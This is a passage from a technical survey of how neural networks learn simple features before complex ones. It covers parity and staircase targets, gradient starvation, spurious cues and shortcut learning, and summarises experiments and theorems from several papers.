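*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) examines what the hidden units respond to after they have grown. While the network's outputs are near zero, the units hardly affect each other. Each unit turns towards a direction in which its output agrees with the labels on average, and grows at a rate set by that agreement. The units with the best agreement soon become much larger than the rest. Their directions depend on the data but not on the number of units.

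In one example, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on an exclusive-or pattern. The inputs form four clusters in a plane, with one class at the left and right and the other at the top and bottom. No straight line separates the classes, but a ReLU unit can respond to any one of the clusters. Almost every hidden unit ended up pointing at one of the four clusters, so the network was in effect a four-unit network. A network with too few units may miss a cluster. The probability of finding all four is roughly 1 − 4·(3/4)^m for m units, which is 77% for 10 units and 99% for 20.

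They also proved that this grouping becomes more extreme as training continues, provided a four-unit network converges as their experiments suggest. The early directions keep growing, while everything else becomes negligible by comparison. If the early directions are shortcuts, long training should make the remaining features harder to use.

To test this, they trained ResNet-18 on images that stacked a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, the digit always revealed the class of the photograph. They then matched digits and photographs at random and trained a simple classifier to recognise the photograph from the network's last-layer features. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. A classifier for the digits reached about 99%.

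Between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy on the photographs fell by about 8 percentage points when the simple classifier had a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The information about the photographs had therefore weakened but not disappeared. The digit was a perfect cue in this experiment, so the network could fit the training data with little or no use of the photographs. Tsoy and Konstantinov also found a preference for the digits when the cue was imperfect and when the initial weights were the usual size.

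### Why parity has almost no early gradient

In the four-cluster example, the two relevant inputs make up most of the data. The problem becomes much harder when they are hidden among many irrelevant ones. Suppose there are d inputs of +1 or −1, and the label is the parity y = x1·x2·x3. A hidden unit applies a smooth function to a weighted sum of all the inputs, with initial weights of about 1/√d. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient for its weight on x1 is the average of

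y·x1·(slope of the unit) = x2·x3·(slope of the unit)

since x1² = 1. The slope depends on x2 and x3 only through the sum, where each has a weight of about 1/√d. Its correlation with their product is therefore about (1/√d)² = 1/d. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, give the general size as d^(−(k−1)/2) for a product of k inputs. The gradient for an irrelevant input is smaller again by a factor of d.

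A single example contributes random noise of about size 1, so a signal of 1/d stands out only after about d² examples. For 100 inputs, leaving out constants and logarithms, the estimates are:

| k | Early signal | SGD steps, one new example each | Examples for a fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

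For k of 2 or more, building features reduces the training needed by a factor of about d compared with a fixed kernel, but each input beyond the second still multiplies it by 100. Exclusive-or, with k = 2, is a borderline case. Its early signal is ten times weaker than that of a single feature, but the number of steps grows with the same power of d for both and differs only in constants and logarithms, so these estimates alone do not imply a long delay for exclusive-or.

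About k·log d examples are enough to identify the k relevant inputs among d, and without noise an algebraic method can find them quickly, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Gradient descent has difficulty because it relies on correlations, and every wrong set of inputs has zero correlation with the label. With 50 inputs and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a triple with two of the right inputs correlates with the label no more than a triple with none. When gradients contain a fixed amount of noise, the number of steps gradient descent needs on any architecture grows as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k.

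Ordinary networks come close to this limit. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of network and task, at least one of four learning rates led to a solution within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Most networks showed no visible improvement for a long time, and then their error dropped suddenly.

Barak and colleagues conclude that during the long plateau, well before the error falls, the slightly larger gradients on the relevant inputs gradually build up the weights on those inputs. If SGD were instead trying weights at random until it found the answer, some runs would succeed very early by luck, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw. A network may therefore have started to learn a complex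 rule while its accuracy is still flat.

### Staircases

A complex rule becomes much easier if simpler parts of it also contribute to the label. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets:

- x1·x2·x3
- x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3

Both targets depend on the same three inputs, and a fixed kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either. A two-layer network trained with SGD can learn the second target from a number of examples proportional to d, but it fails to learn the first from that many.

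The term x1 produces a strong gradient at the start, so some units soon have a large weight on x1. The term x1·x2 contributes the average of x1·(slope of the unit) to the gradient for x2. This average is no longer small, because the slope now depends strongly on x1. The weight on x2 therefore grows, and the weight on x3 then grows in the same way. At each step the network has to learn only one new input instead of three at once.

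The condition is that you can order the terms so that each adds at most one new input. The sum x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1·x2·x3·x4 satisfies it, because the single terms introduce the four inputs one at a time. The sum x1 + x1·x2 + x3·x4 does not, because x3·x4 adds two inputs at once. Abbe and colleagues proved that, for a suitably scaled, very wide two-layer network, the condition is necessary for learning from about d examples, and sufficient except for rare combinations of coefficients.

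Their 2023 paper generalises this to *leap complexity*, the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are in the best order. The staircase has leap 1, and a lone product of k inputs has leap k. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps when the leap L is at least 2, and about d steps when it is 1. In one experiment with d = 100 inputs, the target was the sum of x1 and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The network learned the four terms one after another, with plateaus between them. The largest leap was 5, so the whole target took about d^4 = 10^8 steps. By the same rule, the product of 14 inputs alone would take about 10^26 steps.

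The conjecture has been proved only for certain sums of products, and the proof assumes normally distributed inputs, squared error, a new example at every step, and a modified SGD that trains one layer after the other. The pattern also appears in other settings. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses a target made of two ReLU units. The network first finds the direction midway between them, which has leap 1, and then the direction that separates them, which has leap 2. In *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024), models showed a similar progression on visual tasks such as mazes, where learning an easy part of the solution made the next part easy.

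Decision trees that choose one input at a time share this weakness with gradient descent. According to *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024), they also learn staircases from few examples, but for larger leaps they need a number of examples that grows exponentially with d, far more than the estimate for neural networks.

### When a simple term helps and when it is a shortcut

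Fitting a simple term early therefore does not necessarily lead a network to a shortcut. The term helps if it shares inputs with the complex rule, because the network then has fewer new inputs to find. In the staircase, once the network has fitted x1, it only needs to find x2 to learn x1·x2. The x1 term is also part of the true target, so it remains valid when conditions change.

The cue x3 in the exclusive-or example has neither property. The rule −x1·x2 does not use x3, so training must still find both relevant inputs after a unit gains a large weight on x3. If a unit depends only on x3, the average that drives its weight on x1 is still zero, because x3 is independent of x2 alone. Fitting x3 also weakens the training signal for the product, as it does with a fixed kernel. Qiu and colleagues' experiments have the same structure on a larger scale. In one, the spurious feature is a staircase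 of 7 inputs that correlates with a separate core staircase of 14.

A simple rule that shares an input with the full rule makes the full rule easier to learn, but it can still be a shortcut. Suppose the label is x1·x2 and x2 is +1 in 90% of the training examples. The rule "answer x1" is then right 90% of the time, but its accuracy drops to chance when x2 becomes balanced. Yet a network that has learned this rule already uses one of the two inputs it needs, and the examples with x2 = −1 now produce a clear gradient towards using the other.

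## A simple cue competing with an interaction: the exclusive-or case worked through

In the exclusive-or example, fitting the cue x3 brings the network no closer to the rule −x1·x2. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how much it hinders learning the rule. They followed SGD from the first step and found that the network starts fitting the cue earlier than the rule. Fitting the cue then makes most answers correct, which removes most of the training signal for the rule.

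### The network and its weights

The network has one hidden layer of p ReLU units. Its output is the average over all units of a·ReLU(w·x), where w is the unit's list of d input weights and a is its output weight. Training uses twice the logistic loss and draws a fresh batch of examples at every step. At the start, a is +θ or −θ, and w points in a random direction with length θ, so a typical input weight has size about θ/√d. With θ = 0.01 and d = 100, the output weight has size 0.01 and a typical input weight about 0.001.

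Two parts of w matter most. The *cue part* is the weight on x3. The *interaction part* is the component of w in the direction that helps with exclusive-or. For a unit with positive a, that direction has opposite weights on x1 and x2, so the unit responds to inputs such as x1 = +1, x2 = −1, whose label is +1. For a unit with negative a, it has equal weights on x1 and x2. Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η.

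### How the cue gets ahead

As long as all outputs are close to zero, every example counts equally in the gradient. A unit is active on about half of the examples, and x3 has a correlation of 1 − 2λ with the label, so the weight on x3 changes at the rate a·(½ − λ). It rises in units with positive a and falls in units with negative a. In about half of the units, this weight starts with the wrong sign but soon changes it. With λ = 0.1 and the values above, the rate has magnitude 0.004, so a wrong-signed weight of magnitude 0.001 reaches zero at time 0.25, or after 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

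Once the signs agree, the cue part and the output weight each make the other grow faster, like the two weights in series in the smallest linear network. If a starts at 0.01 and the weight on x3 starts at zero, the weight on x3 is about 0.004 at time 1, 0.036 at time 5 and 0.27 at time 10.

The interaction part grows more slowly at first because most of its gradient cancels. In a unit with positive a, examples with x1 = +1, x2 = −1 and examples with x1 = −1, x2 = +1 both have the label +1, but they push the interaction part in opposite directions, so they cancel if the unit is active on both. A difference remains only when the other inputs nearly balance, so that x1 and x2 determine whether the unit is active. This happens in about 1/√d of cases, because the other inputs contribute about θ to the sum, while x1 and x2 contribute about θ/√d. With d = 100 and λ = 0.1, LaBonte and Muthukumar's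 formulas give a starting rate of about 0.0004 for the interaction part, a tenth of the rate for the cue.

Both parts then grow geometrically. The cue is ahead because it started ahead, and it does not yet suppress the interaction. By the end of the first phase, the sign of the output agrees with x3 on nearly every input, although the outputs are still tiny. The network therefore reaches an accuracy of about 1 − λ before its loss has fallen much.

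### Confident answers shrink the gradient

The *margin* of an example is its label times the network's output, y·f. It is positive if the answer is right, and large if the network is also confident. When the network relies on x3, the margins cluster around +γ in the majority group and −γ in the minority group, where γ is roughly the average squared weight on x3.

With the logistic loss, each example's gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^margin). It is close to 0 for confident right answers and close to 1 for confident wrong ones. For λ = 0.1, the factors are:

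| Margin size γ | Factor in the majority group | Factor in the minority group | Net push on the cue | Total push on the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 |

The last two columns multiply each factor by the group's share of the data, 90% or 10%. The groups push the cue in opposite directions, so its growth slows and stops at γ = 2.2. Both groups push the interaction in the same direction, because the product rule is right for both. But by then each majority example contributes little, and the minority group is small.

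Once a unit's weight on x3 is much larger than its other weights, x1 and x2 very rarely affect whether the unit is active, so the interaction part of that unit practically stops growing.

Qiu and colleagues calculated how much the gradient towards the core feature shrinks when some units have already fitted the cue as well as possible and the others still output almost nothing. The gradient is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the spurious correlation. This factor is 0.36 for λ = 0.1, 0.04 for λ = 0.01 and 0.004 for λ = 0.001.

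The same factor applies to squared error, where the best output based on x3 alone is (1 − 2λ)·x3. The correlation of the remaining error with the product rule is then 1 − (1 − 2λ)² = 4λ(1 − λ), so this amount of suppression does not depend on using the logistic loss.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) described the basic mechanism, in which frequent features deprive rarer ones of gradient, and named it *gradient starvation*. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved a version of this for fixed kernels and the logistic loss. If two features of different strength are coupled through the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

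The paper also tested a remedy, a penalty on large outputs, which limits the margins. In one experiment, shifting the training points slightly made two curved classes separable by a straight line. Without the penalty, a network with 500 hidden units then used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. With the penalty, it learned a curved boundary with more room on both sides. This supports the view that large margins on easy examples cause the problem.

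Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, similarly found that reliance on a shortcut can last. In their linear task, the stable feature determines the label completely, so the shortcut adds no information. Training still produced models that depended more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, because the logistic loss favours large margins. Loss functions that encourage equal margins reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

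### What the theorem states

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proved that, without a competing simple cue, the same kind of network learns exclusive-or in about log(d)/η steps. The number of examples it needs is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem covers the case in which λ·log d tends to zero as d grows. With about as much data as exclusive-or alone would require, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where C is a positive constant, so the two accuracies tend to 1 and 0 as d grows.

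The condition on λ comes from the second phase. By the end of that phase, γ is about log log d, so the gradient factor of a majority example is about e^(−γ) = 1/log d. The cue keeps growing only while this factor exceeds the opposing push from the minority group, which is about λ. The rest of the proof does not require such a strong correlation.

Training may include many counterexamples under this condition. With λ = 0.01, each batch of 5,000 contains about 50. For d = 1,000, 1/log d is about 0.14, so λ = 0.01 looks small enough, but the theorem concerns the limit of large d and gives no exact threshold for a particular network.

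The proof covers only two-layer networks with inputs of +1 and −1, one cue and one core feature. It also requires fresh data at every step and batches larger than d. Under these conditions, it establishes the order of learning and the suppression, but not that the network keeps relying on the cue.

### How long the rule takes to overtake the cue

If λ stays fixed as d grows, the cue stops growing when its margin reaches

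γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ)

At this value the network's confidence in x3 equals the cue's actual reliability. For λ = 0.1, γ* is 2.2, a confidence of 90%.

LaBonte and Muthukumar use a simplified model of one representative unit to estimate what happens next. The unit starts with a weight of √γ* on x3 and a small interaction part of size w0. While the interaction part is small, it grows exponentially at the rate

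R = 2λ(1 − λ)·γ*

and it becomes as large as the cue part at time

log(√γ*/w0)/R

For w0 = 0.01, the results are as follows. The last column assumes a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000.

| λ | γ* | R | Crossing time | Counterexamples seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 12.6 | 126,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.091 | 59 | 59,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.014 | 404 | 40,000 |

Making counterexamples a hundred times rarer multiplies the crossing time by 32, while the number of counterexamples the network is trained on before the crossing falls to about a third. In this model, rare counterexamples delay learning of the rule mainly because enough of them take a long time to appear. The starting size w0 matters less. Dividing it by 10 adds 5.8 to the crossing time for λ = 0.1 and 167 for λ = 0.001.

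Networks trained on real data may show a similar dependence. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) measured the dataset size at which trained networks switch from relying mainly on one feature to relying mainly on another. Making a feature less predictive moved the switch to smaller datasets, as the paper's theory of description length predicts.

The crossing times are rough estimates. The model treats the growth rate of the interaction part as exact, but the proof gives only an upper bound. The model also puts both features into a single unit, where the interaction can use the output weight that the cue has built up. This leads to a wrong prediction for weak cues, so the formula is useful only for strong ones. The predicted crossing time is shortest near λ = 0.2, at 10.7, then rises to 21 at λ = 0.4 and tends to infinity as λ approaches ½. At λ = ½, however, x3 carries no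 information, and a real network would learn the rule without any interference from it.

For those, it gives a plausible order of magnitude. The cue takes a time of about 12.5 to reach γ* for λ = 0.1 if its weight also starts at 0.01. Adding the two times gives about 25, or 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. If the interaction part starts at 0.001 instead, the total is about 620 steps.

### The simulations

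LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated the full network with d = 100, 10 hidden units, θ = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000. When λ was large enough, several units developed a large interaction part around step 500. By then the network had seen 2.5 million examples, far more than one might expect it to need for 100 inputs.

In these runs, the weights on x3 first grew and then shrank. LaBonte and Muthukumar initially explain that the cue overshoots its equilibrium, which weakens the suppression and lets the interaction grow. In their one-unit model, however, the cue approaches the equilibrium without overshooting and declines only because the growing interaction pushes it down. The simulations do not show which explanation is correct.

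Another difference from the one-unit model was that the units separated into two groups, one with a large weight only on the cue and the other with a large weight only on the interaction. The interaction group was larger when λ was larger.

In further runs with 50 hidden units, the minority group had a strongly negative average margin for small λ. For larger λ, its margin eventually became positive and the network classified both groups perfectly, so the suppression was temporary.

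### More complex cues and rules

Qiu and colleagues had earlier studied more complex cues and rules. Their core features and cues were parities or staircases on separate sets of inputs, and they trained a network with 100 hidden units on fresh data in batches of 64. For staircases, they used the sign of the sum as the label.

They found little delay in learning the core feature until the cue agreed with the label in about 80% of examples. Beyond that, training time rose steeply. They suggest this happens because the cue's gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain correlation, and because units that have learned a strong cue are hard to redirect. The first reason cannot explain such a high threshold for a much simpler cue, whose initial gradient is larger at almost any correlation. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) matches the result better. It is 0.96 when the cue agrees with the label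 in 60% of examples and 0.64 at 80%, but it falls to 0.36 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%. However, it declines smoothly, so it does not imply a sharp threshold.

With a limited training set, the delay can become permanent. In Qiu and colleagues' parity experiments with 20,000 examples, the network's answers correlated only weakly with the core feature at the end of many runs, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. A network that sees the same examples repeatedly can also memorise the exceptions instead of learning the rule that explains them. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) argues that, even without a shortcut, success on the training data, learning the real pattern and fitting noise need not advance together.

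The units separated into two groups in these experiments too. With 10% counterexamples and parities of order 4 and 10, some units learned the cue early and kept their large weights on its inputs. The units that later learned the core feature were those that had not responded strongly to the cue at the start. In a four-layer network, the core units of one layer depended mainly on the core units of the layer before.

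Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers by fitting a new last layer to each feature in turn and counting the units that received large weights:

| Dataset | Core feature only or both | Cue only or both | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water backgrounds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| Digits stacked on photographs | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| Faces of celebrities | 149 | 134 | 12 |

These counts depend on the chosen threshold and describe only the last layer. They are still useful evidence that the network can represent the two features largely separately, which helps explain why retraining the last layer can reduce reliance on a cue.

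The order of learning was less consistent than the separation. The network fitted the cue much earlier than the core feature in the parity task, but not in the staircase task. This matters for methods such as Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly, treats its errors as likely counterexamples, and gives those examples more weight in a second round of training. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, such methods found the minority group in the parity task. In the staircase task, the examples they selected overlapped poorly with the minority group, and giving those examples more weight did not improve accuracy on the worst group.

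### Why the network keeps the cue

In Qiu and colleagues' parity experiments, the cue's reliability affected whether the network kept information about it. With 40% counterexamples, this information faded from the units as the network learned the core feature. With 10%, the information remained even after long training, and penalties on large weights did not remove it.

To explain this, they divide the output into a core contribution of size γc and a cue contribution of size γs. The margin is then γc + γs in the majority group and γc − γs in the minority group, so with λ as the share of counterexamples the average logistic loss is

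(1 − λ)·log(1 + e^(−γc − γs)) + λ·log(1 + e^(−γc + γs))

If γc is zero, the loss is lowest at γs = γ*. As γc grows, the best value of γs falls towards half of γ*. Setting the derivative to zero gives this limit as ½·log((1 − λ)/λ), so for λ = 0.1 the best value falls from 2.2 to 1.1. Qiu and colleagues write instead that it falls to zero in the limit.

With a core contribution of 5, for example, the best margins are about 6.1 in the majority group and 3.9 in the minority group. The network classifies both groups correctly but is more confident when the cue agrees. Minimizing the training loss does not remove the cue completely, because the cue still makes the network's confidence slightly more accurate on average. The cue has little effect on the network's answers as long as the core feature remains clear.

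### When the favoured feature or group changes

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari et al., 2024) solves a simpler model exactly, in the limit of many inputs. The model is a linear classifier trained with SGD and squared error on two clouds of points centred on opposite sides of the origin. The label follows the same linear rule in both clouds, but one cloud contains mostly positive examples and the other mostly negative ones, so the cloud a point belongs to is a spurious cue to its label.

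The classifier learns the cue on a time scale of 1/(η(v + Δ)) and the rule on a time scale of 1/(ηΔ), where v is the squared distance of the centres from the origin, suitably scaled, and Δ is the variance within each cloud. In one case, v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, and the cue classifies 90% of the examples correctly. The time scales are then 0.12 and 20, where time is measured in examples seen divided by the number of inputs. The classifier first aligns almost perfectly with the cue, then almost perfectly with the rule.

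As in the fixed-kernel model, gradient descent first learns the direction in which the data vary most. The time scale for learning the rule does not depend on v, so moving the clouds apart speeds up learning of the cue without slowing learning of the rule. In the exclusive-or network, by contrast, a stronger cue slows learning of the rule.

The model can also describe two groups of people or images with slightly different rules. If both groups' data clouds have the same centre, error falls faster at first for the group with the larger variance. With small learning rates, the group with the larger product of data share and standard deviation does better in the end. Suppose one group makes up 75% of the data with a standard deviation of 1, and the other makes up 25% with a standard deviation of 2. The smaller group has the advantage at first, but the larger group has it later because its product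 is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the smaller group. If the centres also differ, the advantage can change twice.

Jain and colleagues also observed these reversals in nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to detect rotated digits, with the digits 0–4 and 5–9 as the two groups. By adjusting brightness, group size and the share of rotated digits, they produced either one reversal or two. On CIFAR-10 photographs, when the less bright group made up 80% of the data, the network did better first on the brighter group and then on the larger one. Measuring at a single point in training can therefore give the wrong impression of which group the network favours.

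Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observed a similar shift from one feature to another on coloured handwritten digits. Colour dominated early in training, and digit shape only later. Random noise in the pictures increased the bias towards colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. Their theory of the shift assumes that separate subnetworks for colour and shape have already formed, so it doesn't explain how they separate.

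## What a trained classifier relies on when several cues predict the label

A network can learn a cue first and still end up classifying by the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's exclusive-or networks did this for larger λ, although the cue suppressed the core feature for a while. But those networks received fresh counterexamples at every step. Image and text datasets contain few or no counterexamples, and networks train on the same ones repeatedly, so reliance on the cue may last.

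### Slabs and stacked pictures

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which each of 50 coordinates alone determines the label. In the first coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five intervals, called slabs, so separating them takes four cuts. A feature counts as simpler here if its decision boundary has fewer straight pieces. All 50 features are equally simple by interaction order, since each depends on a single coordinate.

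Shah and colleagues measured the network's reliance on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the test examples, which keeps the values realistic but removes their link with the label. They scored how well the network's outputs ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all the slab coordinates left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the outputs.

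Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. A network with 2,000 hidden units relied on one linear coordinate and ignored 249 slab coordinates. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so they could learn them.

In the image version, a handwritten 0 sits above a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

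Another experiment made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. In 10% of the examples, the linear coordinate took a random value near zero, so it could predict at most 95% of the labels. The other coordinates, now with seven slabs each, still predicted every label. The networks scored only 94% to 95% on new data, and shuffling the linear coordinate reduced this to 50%. These were the best results from a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay. Accuracy on the training examples was at least 98%, more than the linear coordinate allows, so the networks must have memorised many of the exceptions without learning the slabs.

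The data are highly stylised. In most of the experiments the cue never fails, so no training example favours the slabs or the photographs over it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the image experiment with a smaller network and varied how often digit and photograph agreed in training. When they always agreed, the network scored 0% on at least one group of mismatched test pictures. When they disagreed in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, the network also learned to recognise the photographs well.

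Shah and colleagues also proved a version of their result for a two-layer network trained on data with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a few steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. Puli and colleagues object that the proof describes only early training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn a more predictive feature later.

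### Predictivity and availability

A cue can also have an advantage because it takes up more of the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They varied the two separately in artificial data.

Hermann and colleagues start each example as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The distance between the class averages determines how well each number predicts the label. They then multiply each number by an amplification factor and spread it over 100 inputs along a random direction. A larger factor makes the feature more available but no more predictive. Passing the feature through random nonlinear layers makes it less available.

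A good classifier may have to use both features, so some reliance on the shortcut is justified. Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. It ranges from −1 to 1.

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive than the other. Linear networks showed relatively little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased.

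A kernel calculation in the same paper gives a rule for two-layer ReLU networks. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the 85% feature if that feature's amplification is more than 1.28/1.04 = 1.23 times that of the 90% feature.

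The calculation gives the direction of the bias but not its size. It assumes very small variance within each class and approximates the ReLU kernel. Even with these simplifications, the difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The experiments are stronger evidence that the bias can be large.

Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in images. They trained ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive. They also trained it on images of birds in front of land or water, where the bird was 99% predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, or removing patches of the background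 or its colour, raised that accuracy.

### When a spurious feature does no harm

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, argue that a spurious feature becomes a shortcut only if it is easier for the particular network than the core feature. They measure difficulty by *prediction depth*. At each layer, a simple classifier labels an example from the training examples with the most similar representations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label no longer changes, and it is low for easy examples.

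They tested the idea with ResNet-18 on stacked pictures, using the top half as the cue and the bottom half as the core feature. The cue always matched the label in training. For the test, they replaced the top half with black:

| Core feature (mean depth) | Cue (mean depth) | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes (3.9) | Cars and planes (6.8) | 99% |
| Clothes (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 51% |
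| Japanese characters (5.0) | Cars and planes (6.8) | 98% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50% |
| Digits (2.2) | Cars and planes (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | White patch (1.1) | 69%, varying widely between runs |

The harder cues did almost no harm, although they predicted the label perfectly in training. A network with 50% accuracy may still have learned something about the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network may treat a black top half as evidence for a 1, since a 1 usually contains fewer white pixels than a 0.

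The same cue can be easy for one network to use and useless to another. Murali and colleagues give the example of a white patch that appears in the left corner for even digits and in the right corner for odd ones. A fully connected network can use the patch's position to predict the label, but a network that processes pieces of the image separately and ignores their positions cannot, so the patch does not harm the second network.

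### Starved gradients

The gradient starvation that slowed the exclusive-or network is also one explanation for why a trained classifier keeps relying on a shortcut. *Gradient Starvation* illustrates this with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every example right, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess, even though the book contains the information it would need.

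In one experiment, a network was trained to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training examples but in only 10% of the test examples. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy. A penalty on large outputs raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

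Even with the penalty, the network learned to use colour. On test pictures without digits, where colour was the only cue, both networks were right only 9.4% of the time, which shows that both relied on it. The penalised network's predictions from colour were much less confident, however, so shape could outweigh colour when digits were present.

Colour was both the simpler feature and the better predictor in training, so this experiment doesn't show that the network preferred colour for its simplicity. The paper also reports that its settings were chosen using the test data. A variant of the penalty was tested on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the rarest group was blond men. It raised accuracy on the group the network classified worst from 40% to 83%. Hair colour determines the label in this task, so the network could have ignored gender.

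### Memorising the exceptions

Gradient starvation explains why examples that fit the cue stop contributing to the gradient. Examples that contradict the cue still contribute, but a network can fit them without learning the stable feature. Puli and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear classifier that has 300 inputs. The first is the cue multiplied by 10, the second is the stable feature, which equals the label, and the rest are random noise. The cue agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples.

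The classifier, trained on 1,000 examples with the logistic loss, fitted all of them, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. It was right on about 90% of the new examples where the cue matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't. A classifier that relied more on the stable feature than on the cue would have scored at least 50% on both groups.

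Puli and colleagues' explanation starts from the logistic loss, which never reaches zero. So even after a linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent keeps increasing its weights, which enlarges the margins. The direction of the weights gradually approaches that of the *max-margin solution*, the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

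A simplified case with a single exception among the 1,000 examples shows why this solution can favour the cue. A weight of 1 on the stable feature gives every example a margin of 1, and the weight vector has length 1. The alternative puts a weight of 0.147 on the cue. Because the cue is ten times larger, this adds 1.47 to the margin of each ordinary example and subtracts 1.47 from the margin of the exception.

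Weights on the 298 noise inputs can correct the exception. If each weight is 0.0083 times the exception's label times its value for that input, the exception's margin rises by about 298 × 0.0083 = 2.47, to 1. For any other example, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the margin typically changes by only 0.14 in either direction. Even the smallest of the other margins should be about 1.

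| Solution | Length of the weights | New examples that fit the cue | New exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 1 | right | right |
| Cue plus memorised noise | 0.21 | right | wrong |

The max-margin solution is at least as short as the second of these, so its weight on the stable feature cannot exceed 0.21. The cue must supply most of the remaining margin. New exceptions have different noise, so the correction does not help classify them.

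Memorising more exceptions requires larger noise weights, so Puli and colleagues' theorem requires d to be at least C·k·log(3n), where k is the number of exceptions, n is the number of examples and C is an unspecified constant. The theorem supports the explanation but may not cover their experiment, which has about 100 exceptions and meets this condition only if C is below about 0.37.

Noise also helps explain why linear classifiers rely on the cue here but showed little bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. The inputs in those experiments contained only the two features, so a linear network had no unrelated noise it could use to memorise exceptions.

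### Equal margins

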